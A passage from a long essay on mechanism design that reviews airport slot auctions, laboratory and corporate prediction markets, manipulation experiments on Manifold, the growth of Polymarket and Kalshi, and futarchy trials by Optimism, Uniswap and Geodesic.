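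They tested this with laboratory committees. Where possible, they recruited adults whose jobs were connected to aerospace, so that critics could not dismiss the volunteers as unlike airline staff. As Plott later recounted, changing the default rule changed the outcome even when everyone's payoffs stayed the same. Volunteers playing large airlines that should have expanded usually lost slots, while those playing inefficient airlines kept theirs. Separate committees for each airport also coordinated badly, which mattered because a slot to leave Chicago may be useless without one to land in Washington.

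The report recommended regular sealed-bid auctions in which all winners pay the same price, followed by a market where airlines could trade slots. With ten slots for sale, the ten highest bids would win and each winner would pay the eleventh-highest bid. The trade press had predicted disaster, so the economists tested the specific fears. They found no rampant speculation, and large airlines with high valuations did not set the price, because the highest losing bid did. In controlled tests, the process came close to 100% efficiency.

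Even so, the report recommended a gradual introduction. It left open how to define a slot, how to guarantee that the money would pay for more airport capacity, and which small towns deserved protected access. These were mostly decisions for the government, and more laboratory auctions would not have settled them.

In *A Combinatorial Auction Mechanism for Airport Time Slot Allocation*, Rassenti, Smith and Bulfin (1982) designed an auction that lets airlines bid on packages of take-off and landing slots, because some slots are useful only together. They tested it in the laboratory against separate auctions for each slot.

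### Why the auctions stopped

The Civil Aeronautics Board adopted the 1979 report and promoted it at public hearings. According to Plott, nobody ever criticised the experiments. Opponents argued instead that the Board had no legal authority to hold auctions, and sought support from Congress and foreign governments. The FAA also opposed the plan, and paid another group for experiments that it hoped would contradict the report. The participants in these experiments were industry staff who relied on their own private valuations, so nobody could tell whether the slots had gone to the right bidders. Plott had helped write the original report and was not a neutral judge, but not knowing the participants' valuations is a serious flaw in a test of efficiency.

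The airline committees began to deadlock by 1982. By 1984 the airlines were backing a compromise proposed by Plott, in which they would keep their existing slots, trade them freely and bid only for new capacity. The Department of Transportation proposed a rule to implement it in 1985, and the rule took effect in April 1986. The airlines had accepted the part of the scheme that let them sell slots they had received for free. They had bargained much as the laboratory committees did, refusing to accept less than they already had.

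Auctions came up again when the limits at LaGuardia were due to expire. The government had relaxed the limits in 2000, and the resulting delays were so bad that it cut the number of flights and reallocated some slots by lottery. Ball, Ausubel and colleagues (2007) then drew up detailed rules for a LaGuardia auction, and economists at the US Department of Justice argued for slot auctions in a paper giving their own views. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2005) reported that airlines objected to the new expense, and that Ball argued auctions would be less open to legal challenge because they are transparent.

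In 2008 the FAA proposed auctioning some of the slots at New York's three main airports. According to the Reason Foundation, the established airlines and the Port Authority, which runs the airports, called the plan illegal. The foundation, a free-market think tank, supported auctions and thought the legal claim ridiculous. The government abandoned the plan in 2009. Berardino (2009), in *New US Airport Slot Policy in Flux*, wrote that the plan would have cleared up a very muddled policy.

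Researchers still make an economic case for slot auctions. Ball, Berardino and Hansen (2018), in *The use of auctions for allocating airport access rights*, found strong grounds for regular auctions of temporary slots. *On Airport Time Slot Auctions* (2022) describes wide agreement that letting airlines keep their old slots is inefficient, and offers another auction design for European airports.

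Better experiments would probably not have saved the New York auctions, because the dispute was about who owned the slots and who would have to pay. An airline could accept every laboratory result and still prefer to keep its valuable slots for free. By contrast, Boston's families had no such right to defend, and British hospitals had suffered from the race to hire students early. Adoption is also weak evidence that a mechanism works, since Newcastle used a bad matching rule for 14 years and American cities defended the Boston mechanism with misleading figures.

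## Prediction markets from the laboratory to public exchanges

Auctions and matching systems decide who gets a licence, a job or a school place. A prediction market produces only a forecast, which is easier to check because it can be compared with what happens. Researchers have studied these markets among a dozen students, inside large companies and on exchanges that handle billions of dollars a month, so they can examine the common excuse that disappointing small markets only needed more traders.

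### How trading gathers information

The best-known laboratory test comes from Plott and Sunder's *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (1988). In one version, twelve people traded certificates that would pay 50, 240 or 490 francs, a laboratory currency. If the true value was 50, half the traders received the clue "not 240" and the other half "not 490". No trader knew the value, but together they had enough information to work it out.

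If the three values are equally likely, a trader with the clue "not 240" will value a certificate at 270, the average of 50 and 490, and a trader with "not 490" will value it at 145. If the traders rely only on their own clues, the price should settle at 270. But anyone with the clue "not 50" would value the certificate at 365 and buy at 300. If nobody buys at 300, an attentive trader can conclude that nobody has that clue, so the certificate must be worth 50 and the price should fall to that level.

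A market might fail to combine information like this for several reasons. The traders may know nothing useful, in which case more trading won't help. They may also refuse to trade. A sensible person offered a bet should wonder what the other side knows, and if everyone thinks this way and trades only for profit, nobody will accept. Real markets partly escape this problem because some people enjoy betting or overrate their own judgement. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) lists two problems with ordinary markets: irrational participation and thin trading, when there are too few people for buyers to find sellers.

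Research takes effort, too. If prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody could profit from finding things out, so nobody would bother.

Limited budgets can also distort a price. Suppose 100 traders bet $1 each. Eighty of them think an event has a 5% chance, and the other twenty think it has a 40% chance. Their bets balance at a price of 20 cents, although the average trader puts the chance at 12%.

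### What it costs to move a price

Hanson's remedy for thin trading is an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell and adjusts its price after every trade. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, sets out the version that many companies use. If the program has sold Y contracts that pay 1 when the event happens and N contracts that pay 1 when it doesn't, the price of the first kind is:

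price = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

The sponsor chooses b, the liquidity parameter. The larger it is, the more contracts someone has to buy to move the price. Raising the price from p to r costs:

cost = b × ln((1 − p) / (1 − r))

With b at 1,000, moving the price from 0.4 to 0.6 costs 1,000 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 405, and buys about 811 contracts. The contracts pay about 811 if the event happens, a profit of about 405, and nothing if it doesn't, a loss of about 405. If the true chance is 0.4, someone who buys them to mislead people expects to lose 0.6 × 405 − 0.4 × 405, or about 81.

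That is the cost if nobody trades against the manipulator. If another trader returns the price to 0.4, the manipulator has to spend another 405 to raise it again and expects to lose another 81. The trader who corrects the price expects to gain 81 each time.

All these amounts are proportional to b. The last column of the table shows the most the sponsor can lose on a market that starts at 0.5, which is b × ln 2.

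| b | Cost of moving the price from 0.4 to 0.6 | Expected loss if 0.4 was right | Sponsor's maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.8 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 405 | 81 | 693 |
| 100,000 | 40,547 | 8,109 | 69,315 |

A sponsor who wants to make manipulation a hundred times more expensive must therefore risk a hundred times as much money. The blog post *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* argues that the subsidy parameter b should reflect how important the question is, and notes that the sponsor pays for information that everyone else can read for free.

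A small b also gives honest traders little reason to correct a false price. With b at 10 and contracts that pay a dollar, someone who notices the manipulation can expect to earn about 80 cents for correcting it, so a pilot on this scale depends on people who enjoy being right. But even the 8,109 dollars in the bottom row of the table may be too little to deter someone who wants to mislead a government.

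### A famous result that did not replicate

Plott and Sunder ran three kinds of market. Prices combined the traders' information in two of them, one where everyone received the same payout and one with a separate certificate for each possible outcome. In the third, a single certificate paid different amounts to different people, so a high bid could mean either that the bidder had good information or that the certificate would pay that bidder more.

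The evidence for this success came from five markets. If two theories are equally good, a given one will fit better in all five by chance one time in 32, which is about the p-value Plott and Sunder reported for prices.

In *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* (2019), Corgnet, Deck and colleagues repeated the two successful designs with four times as much data. They registered their plan in advance, recruited 144 students and ran the trading by hand, as the original researchers had. The theory that prices reveal everyone's information no longer predicted prices better than both of its rivals. One certificate was worth 230 francs to some traders if a particular outcome occurred, and nothing otherwise. The last time that outcome occurred in the original market, the average price was 215 francs. In the replication it was 98, not much higher than the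 78 that traders paid the last time the certificate was worthless.

In the published version, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2022) calculated that the original claim now had a very low post-study probability. They then tested a new design, with a separate certificate for each outcome and the same payouts for every trader, and found robust evidence that prices combined the traders' information. Many real prediction markets have both features, so the replication does not show that they fail. But for thirty years, people who cited the original experiment as proof that such markets work were relying on five sessions with a slightly different design.

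### Markets inside companies

*Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) describes twelve markets on sales that Hewlett-Packard ran between 1996 and 1999, each with 7 to 26 traders. Chen and Plott divided possible sales into eight to ten ranges and let employees trade a contract on each, which paid $1 if sales fell in that range. Each market was open for a week, at lunchtime and in the evening, because managers did not want trading to distract people from work.

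When the researchers moved the design into a company, they had to guess which employees had relevant information and persuade busy people to take part, problems that don't arise in a laboratory. They added about five people from the company's research laboratories who knew little about sales, because earlier experiments had suggested that a few uninformed traders keep a market active.

Hanson cites the fact that the markets beat the official forecast in six of eight cases, but mostly by very small margins. In one case the official forecast was wrong by 59.5% and the market by 55.7%. In another the errors were 32.1% and 31.6%. Across all eight, the average error was about 22% for the official forecasts and 20% for the markets.

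The market prices also correctly indicated whether sales would be above or below the official forecast in all eight cases. Eight independent forecasts would all be right by chance one time in 256, but these weren't independent, since six of them came from just two weeks of trading. The official forecast was an unusual benchmark because managers used it to set quotas and pay, which made it partly a target. There are also signs that the forecasters sometimes looked at the market before issuing it.

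Intel later tried another design from the laboratory. *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* reports that this design's forecasts were more accurate than the official ones 59% of the time.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), the largest study of company markets, covers Google, Ford and a basic materials company that the published 2015 version does not name. All three used play money. Google converted it into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 a quarter, Ford gave away a few $100 gift certificates, and the third company only publicised its best traders.

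| Company | Traders | Rival forecast | Reduction in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,465 | Ranges chosen by an expert when setting up the market | About a quarter |
| Ford (car sales) | Part of a pool of 902 | Official sales forecast | About a quarter |
| Third company | 57 | Ranges or midpoints chosen by an expert | 8% to 9% |

Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome, so large misses count heavily. Cutting it by a quarter reduces the typical error by about 13%.

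Ford's comparison is the most demanding, because the company relied on its official forecasts to plan production. The experts at Google and the third company may have put much less effort into choosing ranges than Ford's forecasters put into those forecasts. Ford's comparison is also the least certain, because it covers six models over thirteen weeks and a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

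Google's traders were too optimistic, especially about deadlines. The study's estimates imply that projects priced at a 50% chance of finishing on time did so only about a quarter of the time. People working on a project, and their friends, tended to bet that it would go well. Other experienced engineers bet against them and made money. Optimism also rose with the company's share price. After a 2% rise, contracts on good outcomes cost 3 to 4 percentage points more, but the effect disappeared within two days.

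These biases had mostly disappeared by the end of the study, after about two and a half years. Traders learned, and those who lost money tended to stop trading. A pilot that runs for a few weeks would observe a market when its forecasts are most biased. Ford's markets on new car features may be an example. In the first fifteen days, traders badly overestimated how much focus groups would like features that employees themselves had mixed feelings about. Ford then changed the rules, so nobody can tell whether these forecasts would have improved.

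The number of traders does not explain which markets did well. The third company had by far the fewest, but its prices were the best calibrated, so events priced at 70% happened about 70% of the time. Its managers had chosen the traders for their expertise, almost everyone they invited took part, and the average person made 220 trades, compared with 10 at Ford. At Google, where anyone could join, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* that engineers and other quantitative staff traded more and did better. An AI company might forecast its own safety problems better with fifty well-chosen people than with an open invitation to thousands.

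### Attempts to manipulate prices

In 2006, Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested in a laboratory whether traders could manipulate a prediction market. Traders who were given a bonus for pushing the price up made higher offers, but the others adjusted what they were willing to accept, and prices stayed as accurate as before. In theory, manipulators can even make prices more accurate, because informed traders can profit by trading against them.

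Rhode and Strumpf tried to manipulate prediction markets with real money during the 2000 American presidential election. They made 15 bets in two related markets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small research exchange, and found that the effects soon faded. Reviewers concluded from studies like these that manipulation has little effect after a short transition.

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) reached a different conclusion after a far larger experiment. They chose 817 markets on Manifold, a website where users create markets and bet play money, which they could at the time convert into charitable donations. In each market, they randomly chose to raise the price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 points or do nothing. This created a gap of about 10 points between the first two groups, which other traders could then close.

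| Time since the bets | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | About 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the distortion remained after two months. After a week, other traders had undone 33% of it in markets with an above-average number of traders, and 17% in the other markets. They had undone 47% when the same question also appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting website without a market, and 23% when it didn't. These differences fit the theory, but the evidence for each is fairly weak, and the researchers did not randomly assign the number of traders.

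The effect persisted with real money. When Manifold briefly offered markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi spent about $16 per market to move prices by 4 points in 110 of them. Prices reverted somewhat faster than in the main experiment, but the two groups still differed on every day measured.

These studies disagree partly because they could detect effects of different sizes. Rhode and Strumpf's 15 bets in two related markets could reveal only a large effect, so their failure to find a lasting effect is weak evidence that there was none. Even if they had placed the bets in 15 separate markets as unpredictable as Manifold's, the standard error on a 60-day gap would have been about 8 points, nearly one and a half times the gap that Rasooly and Rozzi found.

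The traders also had different information. In the laboratory, they knew that some people had a reason to push prices up, so they could discount high offers. On Manifold, a 5-point rise looked like an ordinary bet by someone who might know something. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, traders partly adjust their own beliefs towards the price, and the more they do this, the longer a false price lasts. Traders betting on a presidential election can check the price against polls and news, but many Manifold questions have no other public forecast.

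Traders also had little to gain from correcting the Manifold prices. The researchers avoided markets where a 5-point change would cost more than about $2. In a market that started at 50%, a trader who reversed the researchers' largest bet could expect to gain about ten cents.

It is hard to extend these results to a market that matters to a government. Higher stakes would attract more traders and let them profit more from correcting a manipulated price. But Rasooly and Rozzi expect that a price change of the same size could last longer in a very valuable market, because reversing it would take more money and traders would assume that an expensive bet was better informed. They also made only one bet per market, whereas a determined manipulator could keep betting. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on markets with millions of dollars at stake.

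### What billions of dollars changed

Until Polymarket and Kalshi grew, supporters could say that prediction markets had never had a fair test because they were all small. Polymarket's users traded about $7 billion in 2024, and by 2026 the two exchanges together were handling billions of dollars each month. If small markets fail only for lack of traders, this growth should have produced better forecasts on useful questions.

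In his 2026 analysis for Asterisk, Dan Schwarz started with about 194,000 prediction markets from January 2024 to early March 2026 and removed those on subjects he considered useless for decisions. That left 6,797 markets that might help someone, on subjects such as wars, tariffs and interest rates.

Most of the money had gone to markets other than the potentially useful ones. Sports made up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections made up over 80% of Polymarket's. Trading in the potentially useful markets peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 election and had since fallen to about $466 million. The typical market in this group had shrunk proportionally more, from $81,000 to $42,000.

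Schwarz then checked whether markets with more trading were more accurate. He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. More trading was associated with greater accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, but he found no significant relationship in shorter markets. The useful markets became more accurate until early 2025 and then stopped improving.

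This is evidence against the strong claim that money alone produces accuracy, but it doesn't show that extra traders are useless. People may bet most on questions that are hard to predict, which would hide a real benefit. A market can also have a lot of money but few traders if each bets thousands of dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi's finding that false prices faded faster in markets with more traders suggests that extra traders do help.

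Public health markets did not attract enough traders. In 2021, Kalshi opened weekly markets on Covid cases and vaccinations, much as experts had recommended, and they averaged $8,000 of trading each. In one, traders put the chance that German cases would pass 35,000 in the last week of December at 3%. A week later, the Omicron variant arrived and cases passed that number. One such miss proves little, since events with a 3% chance sometimes happen, but Schwarz reports several large misses. He also found no sign that any hospital system or health agency used the prices.

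The AI markets had a different weakness. Kalshi's weekly markets on the best AI model settle according to Arena, a website where people vote for the answer they prefer, so even a perfectly accurate price would predict only a popularity ranking a few days ahead. A regulator could not learn from it whether a model will help someone attack a power grid, however many people traded. Markets on longer-term questions also have a problem with insiders, because the people with the best information about an unreleased model usually have employers who forbid them to bet. OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets.

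Schwarz's company, FutureSearch, sells AI forecasts, so he has a commercial interest in these conclusions. He ends by predicting that people will prefer to ask an AI system. He used his company's tools to sort the markets and his own judgement to decide which were useful, so someone with different priorities would get different totals. For example, he removed Kalshi's whole climate and weather category, although hurricane forecasts could help an insurer or a coastal town.

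Some academic work is more favourable to prediction markets. Roulston and colleagues reported in 2025 that a prediction market forecast the 2024 Atlantic hurricane season better than other methods. That result contradicts any general claim that markets cannot handle climate questions, though it covers only one season. The shares of trading that went to sport and cryptocurrency depend much less on Schwarz's judgement than his totals for useful markets do, and they show that most of the new money did not go to questions of public policy.

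### Accurate forecasts that nobody uses

A forecast can be accurate without affecting any decision. Schwarz classed some markets as helping people interpret the news, and about 85% of the trading in them was on American interest rates, which professional economists and futures markets already forecast. Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, and Schwarz, its former chief technology officer, says they have had minimal effect on institutions. Metaculus has also tried conditional markets, but few people used them.

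Newspapers, however, increasingly quote market prices on wars and tariffs, so energy traders and shipping companies see them without visiting an exchange. Schwarz thinks this helps people follow a crisis that is already news, but he has not seen the media report a story because market prices had moved first.

Companies have sometimes acted on their own markets. At Google, traders thought the company was unlikely to meet its goal of hiring a senior executive, which it had missed for six quarters. A manager responded by changing the plan for the new team and filled the job the next quarter. Ford announced that it had dropped a bicycle carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner partly because of trading in its features markets. Ford's features markets were the least accurate in the study, so a market can influence a decision without being accurate. The decision may still have been sound, because traders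 were too optimistic about most features and yet didn't like these two.

Google's first market eventually faded, and a new one replaced it in 2020. The first market's forecasts had been improving, so poor accuracy is unlikely to be the reason. Employees had started it as a side project, and one of them, Cowgill, left the company in 2009. The market also could not cover some of the most valuable subjects. Google excluded advertising revenue because an accurate price would have given every employee inside information about the company's shares.

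Managers may also dislike what a market reveals. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a famous failure. A market could show the whole staff that their colleagues expected a project to fail, months before managers would otherwise have had to explain the results. An AI company would be tempted to restrict a market too if its staff bet that a model would miss its safety targets, and a pilot on harmless questions would not show how the company would respond.

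Measuring a market's influence is harder than measuring its accuracy. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to choose at random which of Google's goals would have a market and see whether those goals turned out differently from the rest. They calculated that Google had too few suitable goals for the experiment to detect anything but an implausibly large effect, even though the company was running one of the largest corporate prediction markets.

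## Futarchy: letting conditional markets decide

Under futarchy, an organisation can't ignore an accurate forecast, because it commits in advance to the option that traders forecast will have the best result. This makes the traders' job harder, because they have to forecast the result of every option, including those the organisation will never try. Even entirely correct forecasts can lead the organisation to adopt a harmful policy.

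### The procedure

Take again the town that can afford only one of two new bus routes. It chooses in six steps:

1. It lists the options, a northern route and a southern one.
2. It chooses a measure, such as the number of weekly bus passengers a year from now, and says who will count them.
3. It opens a market for each option, with contracts that pay $1 for every thousand passengers.
4. On a fixed date, it compares the prices. If northern contracts cost $52 and southern ones $48, it builds the northern route.
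5. It reverses all trades in the southern market, so anyone who paid $48 gets $48 back.
6. A year later, it counts the passengers. If there are 55,000 a week, each northern contract pays $55, and someone who bought at $52 gains $3.

Some organisations measure success by a specific result, like the passenger count. Others use the price of their own tradable token, which works rather like a share. Using a token price saves them from defining success and waiting for it, but it ties every decision to what investors will pay. Organisations can also compare average prices over several days, so that one late trade doesn't decide the outcome.

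### How a harmful policy can look best

Imagine a country where good and bad times are equally likely. It scores 80 on a measure of welfare in good times and 40 in bad times. A proposed policy would lower the score by 5 in either case.

| | Good times | Bad times | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the policy | 75 | 35 | 55 |
| Without the policy | 80 | 40 | 60 |

Traders know that the government will adopt the policy only in good times, when it feels rich. Bets on the score with the policy will therefore count only in good times, so the correct price is 75. Bets on the score without the policy will count only in bad times, so the correct price is 40. The difference in prices suggests that the policy raises welfare by 35 points, but it lowers welfare by 5.

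None of the traders has made a mistake, because someone who sold the first contract at 55, the policy's true average, would lose 20 every time the bet counted. Even a weak link between the times and the decision is enough. The harmful policy still has the higher price if the government adopts it in 57% of good times and 43% of bad times.

This selection problem arises when a decision depends on information that also affects the outcome and that prices don't yet include. If everyone already knew that times were good, the prices would be 75 with the policy and 80 without it, and the policy would lose.

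In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight imagines a market on Tesla's share price if the board fires Elon Musk. Traders may think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but they may also have heard rumours that the board's chair hates Musk enough to damage the company. Firing him would make the rumours more credible, so the price conditional on his dismissal could be low even if the dismissal itself would help.

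AI Impacts, a research group with seven employees, noticed the same problem at a staff retreat in 2022. The staff bet on how highly they would rate an evening if they spent it on a particular activity, such as sitting in the hot tub. Heninger (2022), in *Notes on an Experiment with Markets*, points out that if people choose an activity, some of them probably wanted to do it already, so the forecast will be higher than the rating the activity would get if someone imposed it on the group. This did little harm because the staff mostly ignored the markets. On the first evening the markets favoured a guitar sing-along, which never took place. The most popular activity of the retreat seems to have been a game of table tennis that nobody had bet on.

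### Whether binding markets avoid the problem

Hanson has discussed the selection problem since 1999. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that it arises only if the decision is based on different information than the prices are, and that it is rare even then. His main remedy is to let the market make the decision, or at least let the decision-makers trade so that prices reflect what they know.

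Dynomight argues that a binding market can still go wrong, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. Traders can buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 for heads. When trading ends, the organisers flip the coin with the higher price and refund all bets on the other.

Coin A is slightly better, but suppose traders expect someone to find out before trading ends whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, the price of its contract will rise, the organisers will flip it, and buyers will get $1. If it always lands tails, the price will collapse, the organisers won't flip it, and buyers will get a refund. So someone who pays 90 cents for a contract on coin B will either gain 10 cents or lose nothing.

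Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, set up this market and arranged to reveal the truth about coin B a day before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a post from the site's newsletter, the price of coin B soon rose to about 90%, which showed that real traders can price a worse option far above a better one. However, the prices were correct by the close, when they would have determined the decision.

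Dynomight then proposed a version in which prices could still be wrong at the close. Each day, the organisers draw a number from 1 to 30. If they draw a 1, the market ends immediately, and if they draw a 2, they reveal the truth about coin B. The market is equally likely to end before or after the truth comes out, and the correct early price of coin B is about 74 cents. If the market ends before the truth comes out, the organisers flip the worse coin. The loss is tiny in this example but could be much larger. By the same arithmetic, a trick coin with only a 45% chance of heads would have an early price of 62 cents and would also be chosen over coin A.

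Changing the payouts can't remove this problem completely. Dynomight considers a market that cancels all bets if the final price is below some cutoff. Two traders might agree about what would happen above the cutoff but disagree about how the policy would turn out below it. Whatever the payout rule, both expect the same return from every bet, so they will bid the same amount. This proves that bids can't always reveal what traders think of a policy, without establishing how often the market will choose the wrong one.

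Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that prices in both coin markets are badly biased. He says the bias arises only when traders set prices before new information comes out and someone then makes a decision based on that information. He advises avoiding that order. An organisation that doesn't know when it will decide could hold a new market just before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options.

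The two largely agree about when prices mislead but disagree about how easily an organisation can prevent it. Hanson recommends measuring prices over a short, known period and offering extra rewards just beforehand to bring out any remaining information. But a short period makes manipulation easier, because someone who wants a particular result has to hold the price up for less time. Averaging prices over several days to prevent manipulation gives new information more time to arrive. Hanson thinks theory can only partly settle such problems and hopes to run laboratory experiments.

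### Leaving some decisions to chance

Random choice removes the selection problem because a coin toss doesn't depend on whether times are good. In one of Hanson's schemes, the organisation rolls two dice before each decision. If both land on one, it tosses a coin to decide whether to adopt the policy, and only bets on these cases count. In the welfare example, the prices would be the true averages, 55 with the policy and 60 without it.

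The organisation would then adopt one proposal in 72 on a coin toss, which is a serious risk if some are dangerous. Traders would also have little reason to take part. A bet on either option would count only one time in 72, because both dice must land on one and the coin must then pick that option. Someone who expects to make $20 on a $100 bet if it counts would earn an average of 28 cents, while the same $100 in a savings account paying 4% would earn $4 in a year. The Manifold newsletter raises a milder form of this objection to all conditional markets, since many of their trades are refunded.

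Hanson therefore suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the policies the market has approved. This avoids adopting bad policies at random, though it sacrifices one good policy in twenty. He expects it to give good estimates of what happens without a policy, but a reader asked whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the rejection being random.

The welfare example suggests that they would. If an ordinary market on rejection includes the random rejections, its price rises only from 40 to about 42, because most rejections still happen in bad times. If a separate market counts only the random rejections, its price is 80, because the organisation draws lots only when it was about to adopt the policy, which happens only in good times. The price for adoption is 75, so comparing the two reveals the policy's harm. But bets in this market would nearly always be refunded, so its sponsor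 would probably have to pay people to trade in it.

### Optimism's contest for grants

In spring 2025, the blockchain network Optimism compared futarchy with its usual committee, the Grants Council. Each method chose five projects from the same list of 22, and each winner received 100,000 of the network's OP tokens. A project that both methods chose received only one grant.

The measure was growth in total value locked, the dollar value of the deposits a project's software holds on Optimism's family of blockchains. Forecasters predicted how much each project's total would grow over 84 days if the project received a grant. They traded with play money, and Optimism gave more of it to people who had already taken part in its governance. The best forecasters could win real tokens, and no one lost anything for predicting badly.

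Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 forecasters took part after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots, over 90% of the sign-ups. The forecasters, almost 89% of whom were new to Optimism's governance, made 5,898 trades. The organisers had expected more interest from existing members, who knew the subject better and received more play money.

Both methods chose Rocket Pool and SuperForm, which left three different picks on each side:

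| | Picks that differed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Futarchy | Balancer & Beets, Avantis, Polynomial | About $32.5 million more growth than the council's picks |
| Grants Council | Extra Finance, Gyroscope, Reservoir | Moderate results, with no great successes or failures |

Most of the difference came from Balancer & Beets. The council had ranked it sixth, one point behind Reservoir. If one council member had scored it slightly higher, both methods would have chosen it and most of futarchy's lead would have disappeared.

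Optimism concluded that futarchy performs at least as well as the council at finding projects that will grow. Three picks on each side can't support that conclusion, because futarchy could be considerably worse on average and still win a comparison this small. The measure also added noise because, as one reader pointed out, the dollar value of deposits can rise without any new deposits when the deposited currencies gain value against the dollar.

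Some evidence suggests that the forecasters had useful knowledge about the projects. They chose the two that grew most, and a random draw of five from 22 would include both only about 4% of the time. But Optimism highlighted this success after seeing the results, and the forecasters also chose the project that did worst of all those either method selected. The two rankings were fairly similar overall. Seven projects appear in both published top tens (Optimism counted six), while two random rankings would typically share four or five.

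The forecasts were far too high. The five winners were forecast to grow by a total of about $239 million but grew by about $31 million. Forecasters expected even more growth than the projects themselves did. Optimism suggests several possible reasons: forecasters using play money risked no real money by inflating their forecasts, projects may have traded to win grants, and the 50 million play tokens used to start the markets may have anchored people's estimates.

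Futarchy can work even if every forecast is too high by the same amount, as long as the forecasts rank the options correctly. But the ranking was also wrong, since Rocket Pool had the highest forecast, $59 million, and its measured deposits stayed at zero. It seems to have been unclear whether to count deposits in Rocket Pool's own software or the use of its token in other projects. The council also ranked Rocket Pool highly, in second place, so the problem was the question and not futarchy in particular.

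### The dispute over the comparison

A council member objected that the council had been a poor control group. It normally studies detailed plans and negotiates with applicants, but the member said that this time it had little more than names on a spreadsheet. The member had left some votes blank and suggested that a random choice of projects would have been a better comparison.

Optimism replied that the council had full control over its process, and that the organisers had advised it to handle these applications as usual because they wanted to test it with its normal advantage in information. Whoever was responsible, the trial compared futarchy with a council that, by this account, had given up much of what makes it useful. Even a much larger trial run this way would show little about the council's usual decisions.

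A separate study, Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, examined whether the futarchy grants had caused any growth. It used a regression-discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff on the assumption that they are otherwise similar. The forecasts for the fifth and sixth projects in the futarchy ranking differed by less than 0.1%, and only the fifth received a futarchy grant. But the sixth, Silo, received a grant of the same size from the council, so the comparison at the cutoff was not between a project with a grant and one without.

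The projects with futarchy grants seemed to grow more. But once the researchers accounted for how each project had been growing beforehand, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant. The 8,514 observations were repeated measurements of only five projects with futarchy grants and 17 without. Five of those 17 had grants from the council. So we can't tell from the study whether the futarchy grants had no effect or a useful one.

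The question put to forecasters contributed to this problem. Suppose one project would grow by $50 million with a grant and $49 million without it, while another would grow by $20 million with a grant and not at all without it. The contest favours the first project, even though the grant would add only $1 million to its growth and $20 million to the second's. To find where grants help most, Optimism would have needed two markets for each project, one with the grant and one without it.

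The contest is good evidence that an organisation can run futarchy once it has dealt with the bots and defined the measure clearly. It is evidence against the claim that people trading play money will produce accurate forecasts. It does not show whether futarchy chooses better than a council, or whether it would with more money at stake.

### A successor with real money

The Uniswap Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency exchange, had worked with Optimism on the trial and planned a version with real money. *Apply Now* (Abolfathi, 2025) announced $900,000 in grants. *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols* (Geer, 2025) describes the first round, in July 2025. Forecasters deposited a digital currency worth a dollar per token and predicted which of four lending services would hold the most deposits on Uniswap's blockchain a month later. The service with the highest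 forecast was to receive $100,000, and the Uniswap Foundation (2025) reports that the grant went to Morpho.

Forecasters with their own money at risk have less reason to make inflated predictions for fun. But this round produced just one decision, a choice among four candidates. Forecasters were also predicting which candidate would have the most deposits, so the round favoured a service that would have been the largest even without the grant.

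### Choosing AI safety projects

Geodesic used Manifold in October 2025 to choose projects for MARS, a training programme based in Cambridge, England, for AI safety researchers. The company had written nine proposals, divided them into three groups by mentor, and planned to run the top-ranked project in each group.

Traders bet on five possible results for each project:

- a post on the forum LessWrong within six months that gains at least 50 upvotes in its first month;
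- at least 150 upvotes, if there is such a post;
- a paper on the preprint site arXiv within nine months;
- acceptance at a leading machine-learning conference, if there is a paper;
- at least ten citations within a year, if there is a paper.

Geodesic did not claim that these were the best measures of research. They reward work that gets attention, which may not be the work that makes AI safer. LessWrong readers could also affect the first two results directly, and Geodesic had advertised the markets there, so a trader could bet on a project and later upvote its post. That hardly matters with play money, but it would if a large grant depended on the vote.

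Geodesic ranked the projects by the average of the five forecasts, and Bailey, who had set up the coin market, spotted a flaw in this. Suppose project A has an 80% chance of producing a paper, and any paper has a 50% chance of acceptance and a 50% chance of ten citations. Project B has a 20% chance of producing a paper, but any paper would certainly be accepted and get ten citations. These percentages add up to 180 for A and 220 for B, so B ranks higher, even though A has a 40% chance of an accepted paper and B has a 20% chance.

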